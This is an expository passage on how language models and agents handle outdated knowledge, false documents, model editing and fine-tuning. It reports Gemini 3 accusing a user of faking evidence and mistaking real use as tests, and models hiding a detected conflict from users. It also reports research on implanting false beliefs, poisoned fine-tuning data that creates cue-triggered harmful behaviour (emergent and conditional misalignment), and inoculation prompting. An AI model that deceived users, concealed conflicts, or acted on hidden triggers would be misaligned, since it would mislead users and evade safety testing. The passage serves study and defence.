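Letting the model choose whether to consolidate gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that agents with this choice kept mostly raw attempts and generally solved more puzzles during training. But in averages over ten runs at step 400, these agents did better only when they updated after every puzzle, scoring 49.0% against 43.2% for agents forced to consolidate. They did worse with eight puzzles per update (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

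*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* describes MemCryst, a system that delays consolidation and keeps the original attempts. At scheduled intervals, it groups similar attempts and has a language model write a procedure from a few of the most useful ones. A separate check compares the procedure with those attempts before the system accepts it. The procedure stays linked to its sources, so the model can later revise it using both old and new attempts.

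One of its revisions narrowed an overly broad lesson on how to examine objects under a lamp. The lesson originally applied if the agent could see the lamp or had picked up the object, and the revised version required both. The desk-lamp lessons in the other ALFWorld experiment lost this kind of condition.

MemCryst completed 63.2% of 600 ALFWorld tasks with both stored facts and procedures, 59.8% with facts alone, and 50.5% with procedures alone. An agent without memory completed 56.2%. The procedures therefore helped only when combined with specific facts about objects and places. The system accepted 154 revisions to its procedures, but a version that never revised them completed only seven fewer tasks.

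Another test kept MemCryst's memory fixed and replaced its procedures with retrieved attempts. MemCryst succeeded on 75% of 100 new tasks with the procedures and 72% with the attempts, too small a difference to show that the procedures were more accurate. However, the procedures reduced retrieved text by about 62%. None of these tests included a version that rewrote its procedures without access to the original attempts, so they can't show how much of MemCryst's performance depends on keeping those attempts.

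## Gemini 3 and the evidence that it was 2025

An agent can revise the lessons in its memory store after every task, but the knowledge in a language model's weights normally stays fixed after training ends. Later information reaches the model only through its context window, where it may contradict the weights. This happened in November 2025, when Google gave Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, access to Gemini 3 a day before its public release. The model wouldn't accept his statement that the year was 2025.

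*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account. He showed the model articles and images from 2025, and it replied that they were all fake. It accused him of using generative AI to trick it and cited tiny details in real image-search results as proof. Karpathy later realised he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model ran searches and accepted the date. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of TechCrunch's report, adds that the model then confirmed the headlines he had given it, including a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and apologised.

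Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. If those instructions gave an old date, the model had another reason to reject the date he gave. A single conversation can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates a problem for any model with fixed weights.

### Knowledge that stops at a cutoff

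A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. According to TechCrunch, Gemini 3's data ran through 2024. Developers usually spend months on further training and testing after the cutoff, and people then use the model for months or years. Each new session starts with the same weights, so the same argument about the date can happen again. An agent's information can also be out of date because its memory store holds old records or because it was restored from an old checkpoint.

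A genuine article published after the training cutoff should override the model's older knowledge for the rest of the conversation. If the model treats the article as part of a fictional scenario, it makes a splitting error by assigning the new facts to a separate context and continuing to rely on the old ones. Accepting a false article is a merging error, but the damage ends with the session unless the false information is saved.

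The two kinds of article can be hard to tell apart because a model's weights contain nothing about a product released after the cutoff or a product that someone invented. Real changes can also be large enough to look like mistakes. For example, when Gemini 3 finally searched the web, one of the facts described as "wild" in its replies was Nvidia's value of $4.54 trillion.

### The odds that time has passed

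The odds calculation from the commute example also works here, with "time has passed" and "this is staged" as the competing explanations. Nearly all of a model's training text dates from before its cutoff, so a model that estimates the current date from this text will give any later date a very low prior. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that November 2025 has arrived, and that a user is 100 times as likely to present articles from that month if they are real as if they are staged. The posterior odds are still about 100 to 1 against the true date.

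That prior ignores the delay between training and use. If Gemini 3's data ended in December 2024, its release came about 11 months later. If people used it evenly over the following year, the average conversation would happen about 17 months after the cutoff. The public could not have used the model in 2024. A more sensible prior might be 95% that time has passed, which leaves 5% for tests and fiction.

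The table gives the probability that time has passed under each prior, assuming that search results about 2025 are 10,000 times as likely if the date is real as if it is fake. The ratio is this high because the user can't easily fake search results.

| Evidence so far | Prior that ignores the delay | Prior that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 95% |
| The user's articles | 1% | 99.95% |
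| The user's articles and the model's own search | 99% | over 99.99% |

More articles from the same user would add little, as with any repeated claim from one source. The jump after the search fits what happened to Karpathy, although nobody has shown that Gemini 3 calculates anything like these odds. If the whole session might be a test, the search results could be fake too, and would then barely change the 1%.

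By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 was wrong to treat unfamiliar details as proof of forgery. Both a real photograph from 2025 and a fake one would contain such details, so they hardly favour either explanation, even though they are surprising given what the model learned in training.

### False documents that override correct knowledge

Controlled studies have more often found the opposite failure, in which a model accepts false text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked eight models questions without any documents, then had ChatGPT write passages that supported different answers. Earlier researchers had usually swapped one name for another, which left clues to the original answer, such as a mention of the Washington Monument in a passage that names London as the capital of the United States. Models tended to keep their own answers when shown these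 crude edits, but they usually adopted the answer in a coherent passage.

On questions about people, films and similar subjects, GPT-4 kept its own answer 9% of the time when it was given two passages against that answer and none in favour. Adding one passage in favour raised this to 50%, and with one passage on each side it was 65%. These percentages exclude replies of "uncertain". Changing its answer was not always a mistake, since almost half of GPT-4's original answers to these questions were wrong.

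*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) separated useful corrections from harmful ones. It tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. Each question came with a relevant document, and in some versions the researchers had altered the answer. The table shows how often each model followed the document.

| Model | Only the document was right | Only the model's own answer was right |
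|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many false ones. In a study that tested only false documents, a model that ignored every document would have scored best.

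Models were less likely to adopt a document's answer when it was far from their own. In one example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted a false figure of 45 mg from an altered document, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency protects against absurd errors but not plausible ones, and it would also make a model less likely to accept a true report of a large change since its training cutoff. Wu and colleagues found that models were more likely to adopt a document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own, and used this finding to improve accuracy.

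### Earlier answers and instructions

Newer models can be even more compliant. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question was paired with a sentence stating a false answer. In one condition, the model saw only that sentence and the question. In another, the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

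| Model | Sentence and question only | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. Claude and GPT-5.5 could evidently recall their own answers even with the false sentence in the document, but by default they treated the sentence as what they should report.

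When models had already given their own answer, they held on more firmly to facts about well-known subjects than obscure ones. GPT-5.5 gave way on 95% of questions about the most obscure third of subjects and 71% of questions about the best-known third. Both conditions were present in Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3, since the model's earlier denials stayed in the context window and the year is implicit in a huge amount of training text. However, committing to an answer first hardly changed how Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved, so this effect may not explain what Gemini 3 did.

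The results overstate how often false text overrides correct knowledge. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct knowledge to override. The false answers were sampled at random, and some were impossible, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

### Conflicts that never reach the user

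A model can also detect a contradiction without mentioning it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that all five tested models could reliably answer without help. For each question, a language model wrote a persuasive document supporting a wrong answer. The documents therefore contradicted knowledge the models had been shown to have, which removes the main weakness of the film questions.

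When the models had to pick an answer and briefly justify it, they usually picked the false one, and only about a third of their responses flagged the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would see.

Luo and colleagues then put the documents into realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible. Higher stakes made little overall difference to the flagging rate. GPT-5.4 tended to carry out the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. The models judged plausibility, so experts might rank the documents differently. The models also sometimes flagged a conflict in documents that supported the correct answer,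 so more frequent warnings would not always be an improvement.

Gemini 3's reasoning and reply also differed when its doubts were mistaken. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked it to edit her work. The reasoning summary that Google shows users described the newsletter as fiction set in 2025 and GPT-5 as a model it could not verify. The reply contained the edits she wanted but did not mention any of this. A user who doesn't open the summary wouldn't know to correct the assumption.

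### Dates, searches and source checks

Blair's experience also suggests that stating the date may not be enough. Her system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, and Gemini 3 treated it as a date in the future. A stated date is strong evidence of the current date only if it appears much more often in real sessions than in staged ones, and tests and fictional scenarios include dates too. The prompt could also explain that the training data ended many months ago, so the model should expect unfamiliar products and office-holders. That would address the faulty prior directly, though these reports don't test it. Software should take the date from a clock at the start of each session, because an old date left in the prompt makes the problem worse.

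Search gives the model evidence from outside the conversation. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users report that this earlier model gave the right date in Google's web app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, Google's developer tool. One reply attributes the difference to the app's tools, such as search. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user reports that Google's coding tool gave made-up links for claims about a war, while the web app found working ones. These are individual complaints, but they fit Karpathy's experience.

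Search also exposes a model to more false text. Counting sources is a poor defence, because Xie and colleagues found that models generally chose the answer that more passages supported, even when one language model had written most of those passages. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed false answers less often, but their overall accuracy fell. A model that retrieves more documents therefore still needs to check where they came from.

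A general instruction to trust or distrust documents doesn't solve the problem either. Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge worked well against false claims about films, but it would have made Gemini 3 even more likely to reject the date. A better rule would account for how often a fact changes, as the hazard rate does in change-point detection. A 2008 film will still have the same director in 2026, so a document that names someone else is probably wrong. The holder of a public office may well have changed since the cutoff, so a credible recent report should usually override the model's stored knowledge.

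### Real requests treated as tests

Search doesn't help much if a model treats the results as part of a test. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from February 2026, gives several examples of this from Gemini 3.0 Pro with search turned on. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but suggested in its reasoning that the news reports were satire or came from an alternate reality. In another case, it took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested. Its answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main visible problem was wasted time and computation.

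This mistake could do more harm when an agent takes actions, because it might be less careful with a real purchase or file if it treats the situation as simulated. Blair reported in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that the model often mistook ordinary use for an evaluation. During casual coding tasks, its estimates of the probability that it was being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%. These estimates are weak evidence of how the model will act, since asking for them may itself suggest a test.

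Blair suspects that training on too many evaluations gave the model too high a prior probability of being in one. Suppose 99% of the tasks in training are tests but 5% of sessions after release are. If a request is 20 times as likely in real use as in a test, a model that keeps the training prior will put the probability of a test at 83%. With the correct prior, it would be about 0.3%. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the cause is training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to take control of a model. These reports include no experimental evidence for either explanation.

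Another commenter proposes training the model on a description of its own situation, including that recent news will surprise it as it would someone who had spent months in a cave. This could correct the prior in every session without relying on the prompt. It could also make the model easier to deceive with invented news, so a fair test would mix real events from after the cutoff with plausible fakes, as ClashEval mixed right and wrong documents.

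Most reports of models mistaking real events for tests are anecdotes about Gemini models up to early 2026. They don't establish how common the mistake was or whether later models still make it. The controlled studies include newer models, but they tested false documents rather than true news that looks false.

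## Edits and fine-tuning that change a language model's weights

A correct answer in the context window lasts only for that session, so developers also look for ways to correct a model permanently. Retraining a large model after every mistake costs too much. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, is cheaper but can damage knowledge that the examples don't cover. Model editing is meant to change one answer without affecting the others. Some editing methods change a few of the original weights, while others freeze them and store corrections in a small added component.

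Either way, the editor has to decide which future questions a correction applies to. If it applies to too few, the model still gives the old answer to a rephrased question, as it would after a splitting error. Applying it to too many is a merging error, because it changes answers that were already right.

### GRACE's rule for a new correction

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, described an editor that makes this decision with distances. GRACE attaches a list of corrections to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has three parts:

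- The key is the list of numbers that the previous layer produced for the question the model got wrong.
- The value is another list of numbers, which GRACE trains until the rest of the model gives the right answer.
- The radius sets how close a later question must be to the key for the correction to apply.

When a question arrives, GRACE finds the closest key. If the question falls within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise the model runs as it did before.

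When someone reports an error, GRACE measures the distance from the question to the closest key. If the distance is greater than that key's radius plus the default radius for new entries, or if the list is empty, GRACE creates an entry. Otherwise, it compares the new answer with the stored one. If they agree, it widens the existing entry by the default radius. If they conflict, it creates an entry for the new answer and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

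Suppose each key has only two numbers, so that questions are points on a plane, and the default radius is 1. The first correction is at (0, 0) with the answer "45 minutes", and GRACE creates entry A there with a radius of 1. A second question at (1.5, 0) should also get the answer "45 minutes". It is 1.5 from A, which is less than 1 + 1, so GRACE widens A's radius to 2.

A third question at (1.2, 0.9) should get the answer "20 minutes", but it is also 1.5 from A and now falls inside A's circle, so the model answers "45 minutes". GRACE creates entry B at the new point and gives both entries a radius of 0.75. This fixes the third question but undoes the second correction, because (1.5, 0) is 1.5 from A and about 0.95 from B, outside both circles. The model goes back to its original wrong answer there until someone reports the error again.

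GRACE has no operation for replacing an outdated answer. It treats every conflict as evidence that two questions differ, which is right for similar questions about different train lines but wrong when one line has a new timetable. If a user asks exactly the same question after the change, the distance between the old and new questions is zero. The published procedure, read literally, then sets both radii to zero, so neither correction ever applies. The software may handle this case differently.

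### Sequential edits and rephrased questions

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on long series of real errors in small models. One model answered factual questions, and another sorted US Supreme Court cases by topic. The table gives each model's scores after all the edits, first on its original test data and then on the corrected examples.

| Method | Questions | Court cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
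| Fine-tuning on each error | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Regular retraining on all past errors | 0.27 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.83 |
| GRACE | 0.69 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.82 |

GRACE needed only 137 entries for 1,000 corrections to the question-answering model. It did less well on the court cases, where the score on older cases fell by 18 points. The rules for assigning topics had changed, so similar cases from different periods could correctly have different labels. GRACE matches cases by their text and has no separate record of the period, which may be why some newer labels spread to older cases.

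In a third test, GRACE made 1,392 corrections to invented biographies and barely affected GPT-2's predictions of ordinary web text, while fine-tuning severely degraded them. But GRACE used 1,341 entries, almost one per correction, because nearly every correction was a different sentence. Hartvigsen and colleagues also acknowledge that GRACE edits each fact in isolation. If an editor changes the model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-latest pandemic stays the same.

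In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) later found a more basic weakness. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1,000 corrections, then asked it the questions those corrections covered, in the original and in different words, along with unrelated questions.

| Editor | Original wording | Different wording | Unrelated questions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
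| AlphaEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

GRACE stored nearly every correction but almost never applied one to a rephrased question. The contrast with its original results may be partly due to differences in the tests. In a longer experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues included several wordings of each question in the stream of corrections, which allowed GRACE to widen its entries, while Fang and colleagues supplied only one wording. The size of the weakness is also uncertain, since *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of around 0.3 for GRACE on rephrased questions.

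Fang and colleagues' editor, HoReN, keeps GRACE's list but matches questions to keys by direction instead of distance. Suppose a key is (3, 4), a rephrased question is (6, 8) and an unrelated question is (4, 0). The unrelated question is closer to the key, at a distance of 4.1, than the rephrased question, at 5. But the rephrased question points in the same direction as the key, so its similarity is 1, while the unrelated question has a similarity of 0.6. This change raised the score on rephrased questions from 0.07 to 0.33.

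HoReN also moves each question a tenth of the way towards a weighted average of the stored keys before it looks for a match. If one key is clearly the most similar, that key dominates the average, so the question's similarity to it might rise from 0.77 to 0.81 and pass a threshold of 0.80. An unrelated question resembles all the keys about equally and hardly moves. The score rose to 0.93 with this step.

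AlphaEdit changes the original weights, but only in directions that a fixed sample of earlier knowledge doesn't use. That sample can't include what later edits add. On the same Llama model, AlphaEdit's score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 0.65 after 2,000 edits to 0.03 after 5,000. HoReN stayed above 0.89 on all three measures through 50,000 edits.

HoReN did worse on questions that share a subject with a corrected fact. It often changed answers it should have left alone, scoring between 0.63 and 0.68 on preserving them. When a new correction conflicts with a stored one, HoReN keeps the old entry and adds another. Fang and colleagues list facts that change over time as a problem for future work.

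Other editors make different compromises. *WISE* (2024) uses the term "impossible triangle" for the difficulty of simultaneously applying corrections reliably, extending them to new wordings and leaving unrelated answers unchanged. It stores all corrections in a separate, fixed-size set of weights. MEMOIR adds an empty copy of one layer and lets each correction change only some of its columns, so later corrections overwrite less. Similar questions tend to select similar columns. If a question's selection doesn't overlap enough with any stored selection, the added layer stays off. *LadderEdit* (2026) addresses storage requirements, which grow in proportion to the number of corrections if each keeps its own full record. HoReN adds about 4 million parameters per 1,000 corrections, or roughly 200 million for 50,000.

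### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

A model can give a corrected answer without using the new fact anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how closely an added fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They call this "belief" and measure it by whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether it still states the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles that for true statements.

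They implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they compared three methods:

- Prompting used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts.
- Direct editing used AlphaEdit, with the fact and its background broken into single-sentence changes.
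- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applied it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually gave answers consistent with the false fact, unless the fact was absurd. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

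The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their information might be false, asking them to find errors in a text that supported the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. Longer reasoning didn't help a second model, Qwen3-32B, reject false claims, although the test stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

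The internal tests used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. A standard probe classified most facts from prompts or documents as true. A stricter probe, trained on examples of implanted facts, still identified most of the false ones. It missed only the most plausible facts from the document method, including all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

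This is encouraging for updating a model with real news, because a recent event usually contradicts little of what the model learned earlier, and such facts were the easiest to implant deeply. But implanting one fact takes tens of thousands of documents, whereas GRACE needs a single corrected question. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description, which agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples reduce forgetting.

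Training on facts that contradict basic knowledge seems to add to the old knowledge instead of replacing it. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The wording of the request determined which version the model used. Part of the stricter probe also responded to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts as hypotheses. However, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected those instead.

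The document method also needed protection against merging errors. Without the web pages and a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to mention the new fact when answering unrelated questions. The model did not have to learn to produce the tag. During training, it could associate the tag with documents about that subject, so its tendency to mention the fact could depend on the tag instead of spreading to unrelated answers.

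### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can spread a pattern of behaviour much further than it spreads a fact. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked and without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

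Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests, so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on computer security. These models gave almost no harmful answers in the standard test, and the same was true of models trained on secure code, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the broad change. They suggested that the teaching purpose explains why the assistant would write insecure code without any bad intention.

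Bayes' rule shows why a stated purpose could have this effect. Suppose the prior odds that an assistant is malicious are 1 to 1,000. A malicious assistant would slip insecure code into 90% of such tasks, and a well-meaning one would do it by mistake in 1%. Each example is 90 times as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from a well-meaning one, so two independent examples raise the odds to about 8 to 1 in favor of malice. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would supply it equally often, so the example is no evidence of malice. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training examples more predictable, though it doesn't explicitly calculate these odds.

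On this reading, the original training caused a merging error, in which the model treated examples from one narrow situation as evidence about how an assistant behaves everywhere. A stated purpose gives the odd behaviour a separate source, as an inferred latent cause does.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that a model also became misaligned when they fine-tuned it on answers expressing harmless but eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still picks up malign intent from these answers. Another possibility is that any strange behaviour pulls a model away from its usual character as an assistant.

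### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues used the effect of a stated purpose to develop a training method called inoculation prompting. A developer adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In a simple test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

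They explain the result by how surprising the training answers are to the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, and answers that are already probable require little adjustment. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering in Spanish without an instruction to do so and an 80% chance with one. The instruction lowers the surprise, measured as the negative natural log of the probability, from 3.9 to 0.22. In a standard language model, the size of the gradient on the chosen answer's score is one minus the answer's probability, so it falls from 0.98 to 0.20.

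Three results support the idea that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising:

- For the insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment. A very similar one about writing code, without the mention of errors, did not.
- The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced misalignment from insecure code, from cheating on tasks and from eccentric tastes.
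- Some instructions made sense only to a model that had learned an invented association, such as "Alice" with capitals and "Bob" with Spanish. They worked after the model had learned the association but not before.

Training with the "evil assistant" instruction prevented the broad change in behaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed. If the models had assigned everything in the examples to a separate "evil assistant" context, the insecure code should have disappeared along with the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction targeted only the malice.

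### Habits that standard tests miss

A lack of harmful answers in standard tests could also mean that the model now gives them only in response to a cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues after several treatments that appear to prevent emergent misalignment. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first in the usual way and then with added features that resembled the training data, such as a system prompt with an instruction to put the answer in a Python template. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

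| Training | Model | Usual questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing a small share of ordinary chats into the insecure-code training data was enough to make the model look safe in ordinary chat, but it hardly changed the model's answers after a coding cue. For GPT-4o, training on ordinary chats after the insecure code removed much more of the problem than mixing the two.

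The teaching examples matter because they had served as evidence that a good purpose prevents the harm. In that test, the cue was a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, and it produced harmful answers about subjects unrelated to security, such as the roles of women and men. But the effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so a stated purpose may protect some models much better than others.

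The cue for harmful answers can be an ordinary topic. In one set of recipes used for fine-tuning, 20% contained poison, and all the poisoned ones were for fish. GPT-4o trained on this set gave no harmful answers to the general questions, but it gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry and to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to include a fishing trip in a safety test.

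Inoculation prompting also leaves cues that can trigger harmful behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with harmless system prompts. A prompt calling the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought harmful answers back. The same prompts did not elicit harmful answers from the original model or from one trained on secure code.

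In another experiment, a small part of the training data consisted of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, written in an unusual format. A model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most training runs. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Answering as Hitler is one way to follow that instruction, which could account for part of the rise. But some models also gave the name after being told never to adopt an unexpected character.

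### Contexts, weaker learning and surface cues

These experiments let us compare several explanations for why a stated purpose or an instruction limits the spread of bad behaviour. One is that the model associates the examples with a separate context. If so, the behaviour should return when that context does, and it did in nearly all the tests. This also explains why a little ordinary chat was so effective, since the chat shows that the bad behaviour belongs only to coding tasks.

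A model that inferred contexts from meaning should treat "adopt an unexpected character" and "never adopt an unexpected character" as different situations. Both instructions could bring back the same behaviour, which suggests that the model had learned to respond to a few words or to the general form of the instruction. Fine-tuning reinforces any feature that predicts the right answer in the training data. If every bad example begins with a similar sentence, the model can fit the examples without learning exactly what the sentence means.

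Surprise offers an explanation without contexts, in which the instruction weakens what the model learns. This explains why the instruction's content matters during training, but it doesn't by itself explain why an inoculated model can show the behaviour more strongly, when the cue is present, than a model trained without inoculation. General damage is also an unlikely cause, at least for the fish-recipe model, which scored as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness.

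Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general behaviour and adds a habit that depends on features of the training examples. Mixing in good data or adding an instruction mainly reduces the general shift. This proposal fits the evidence best, and it can include the surprise account, because training pushes the model less towards a general change when an instruction already predicts the behaviour. A conditional habit is similar to a separate memory for a context, except that the habit may depend on the wording of the examples rather than the situation they describe.

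The type of training data also affects how strong the conditional habit becomes. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 and trained it to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With the original instruction in place, it gave harmful answers to 21.6% of the test questions when trained on another model's answers and 11.6% when trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% when trained on another model's answers alone and 3.1% when those answers included the model's reasoning. The reasoning often includes a justification for the wrong answer, so it may explain the behaviour more fully than the instruction alone.

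This could help explain why inoculation has worked better in practice. Dubiński and colleagues recount that Anthropic researchers found it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a model that learned from its own attempts and reasoned throughout. Those tests left out the training instruction, so they may have missed some conditional behaviour. In the same work, safety training on chats eliminated harmful behaviour in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

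A developer who knows what went into the training data can test for these habits by adding the format, subject and typical phrases of each data set to the safety questions. Comparing the results with those from a model trained on clean data shows whether these cues alone cause the harm. Testing is much harder when the data came from many teams or outside suppliers, because nobody may know which examples were bad.

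### Sparse and frequent weight updates

Regular updates to the weights would repeat these risks with every batch of new data. Sparse memory fine-tuning limits the damage by changing only the few memory-layer slots that the model uses much more for the new data than for ordinary text.

One way to choose the slots, borrowed from document search, is to count how often the model uses each slot on the new data and multiply that count by a factor that is higher for slots it rarely uses on ordinary text. Suppose the model uses slot A 40 times and slot B 8 times on the new data. In a sample of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, it uses slot A in 900 batches and slot B in only 4. If the factor is ln(1,001 / (n + 1)), where n is the number of sampled batches in which the model uses the slot, slot A scores 40 × 0.105 = 4.2 and slot B scores 8 × 5.3 = 42. The update would change slot B and leave slot A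 alone, because too much other knowledge depends on A.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* measured how much a model forgot after training on new facts. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 89% after training all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the score fell by 11%, although the model learned the new facts equally well. The method protects old knowledge by updating only a few memory slots. It doesn't check whether the new data are true, whether they replace an old fact, or whether they apply only in one situation.

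An 11% loss would also be serious if it happened with every update. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue that methods that keep updating the main model are prone to catastrophic forgetting even when the updates are sparse. Like Xu and colleagues, they recommend storing new experience in an external memory and updating the weights only occasionally. This untested plan would give an operator time to find contradictions and bad examples before they reach the weights, but the agent would depend on retrieval in the meantime.

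Some companies already update much more often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has trained its Composer model on data from users' sessions and released new versions as often as every five hours. At that rate, there would be 144 updates in a 30-day month. If each had a 0.1% chance of adding a harmful habit that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such habit in a month would be about 13%. Frequent releases also provide feedback sooner, so a fault that users can see may not last long, but a habit that appears only after an unusual cue could survive many releases.

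Faults in the weights are also harder to reverse than faults in a list of corrections. An operator can inspect GRACE's entries and delete a bad one without affecting the rest. Fine-tuning does not store updates as separate entries, so the reliable way to remove a bad update is to restore a copy of the weights saved before it, which also removes every good update made since.

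## Agents restored from a checkpoint or copied

Developers can save a running agent's state as well as a model's weights. This saved state, called a checkpoint, includes the agent's conversation, its files and its place in a task. Developers can restore the agent to a checkpoint, fork it by starting a separate copy from one, or merge the branches again. These operations let an agent recover from a crash or try two approaches without starting over. But the agent may have sent emails or spent money since the checkpoint, and restoring it doesn't undo those actions.

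### The school laptop

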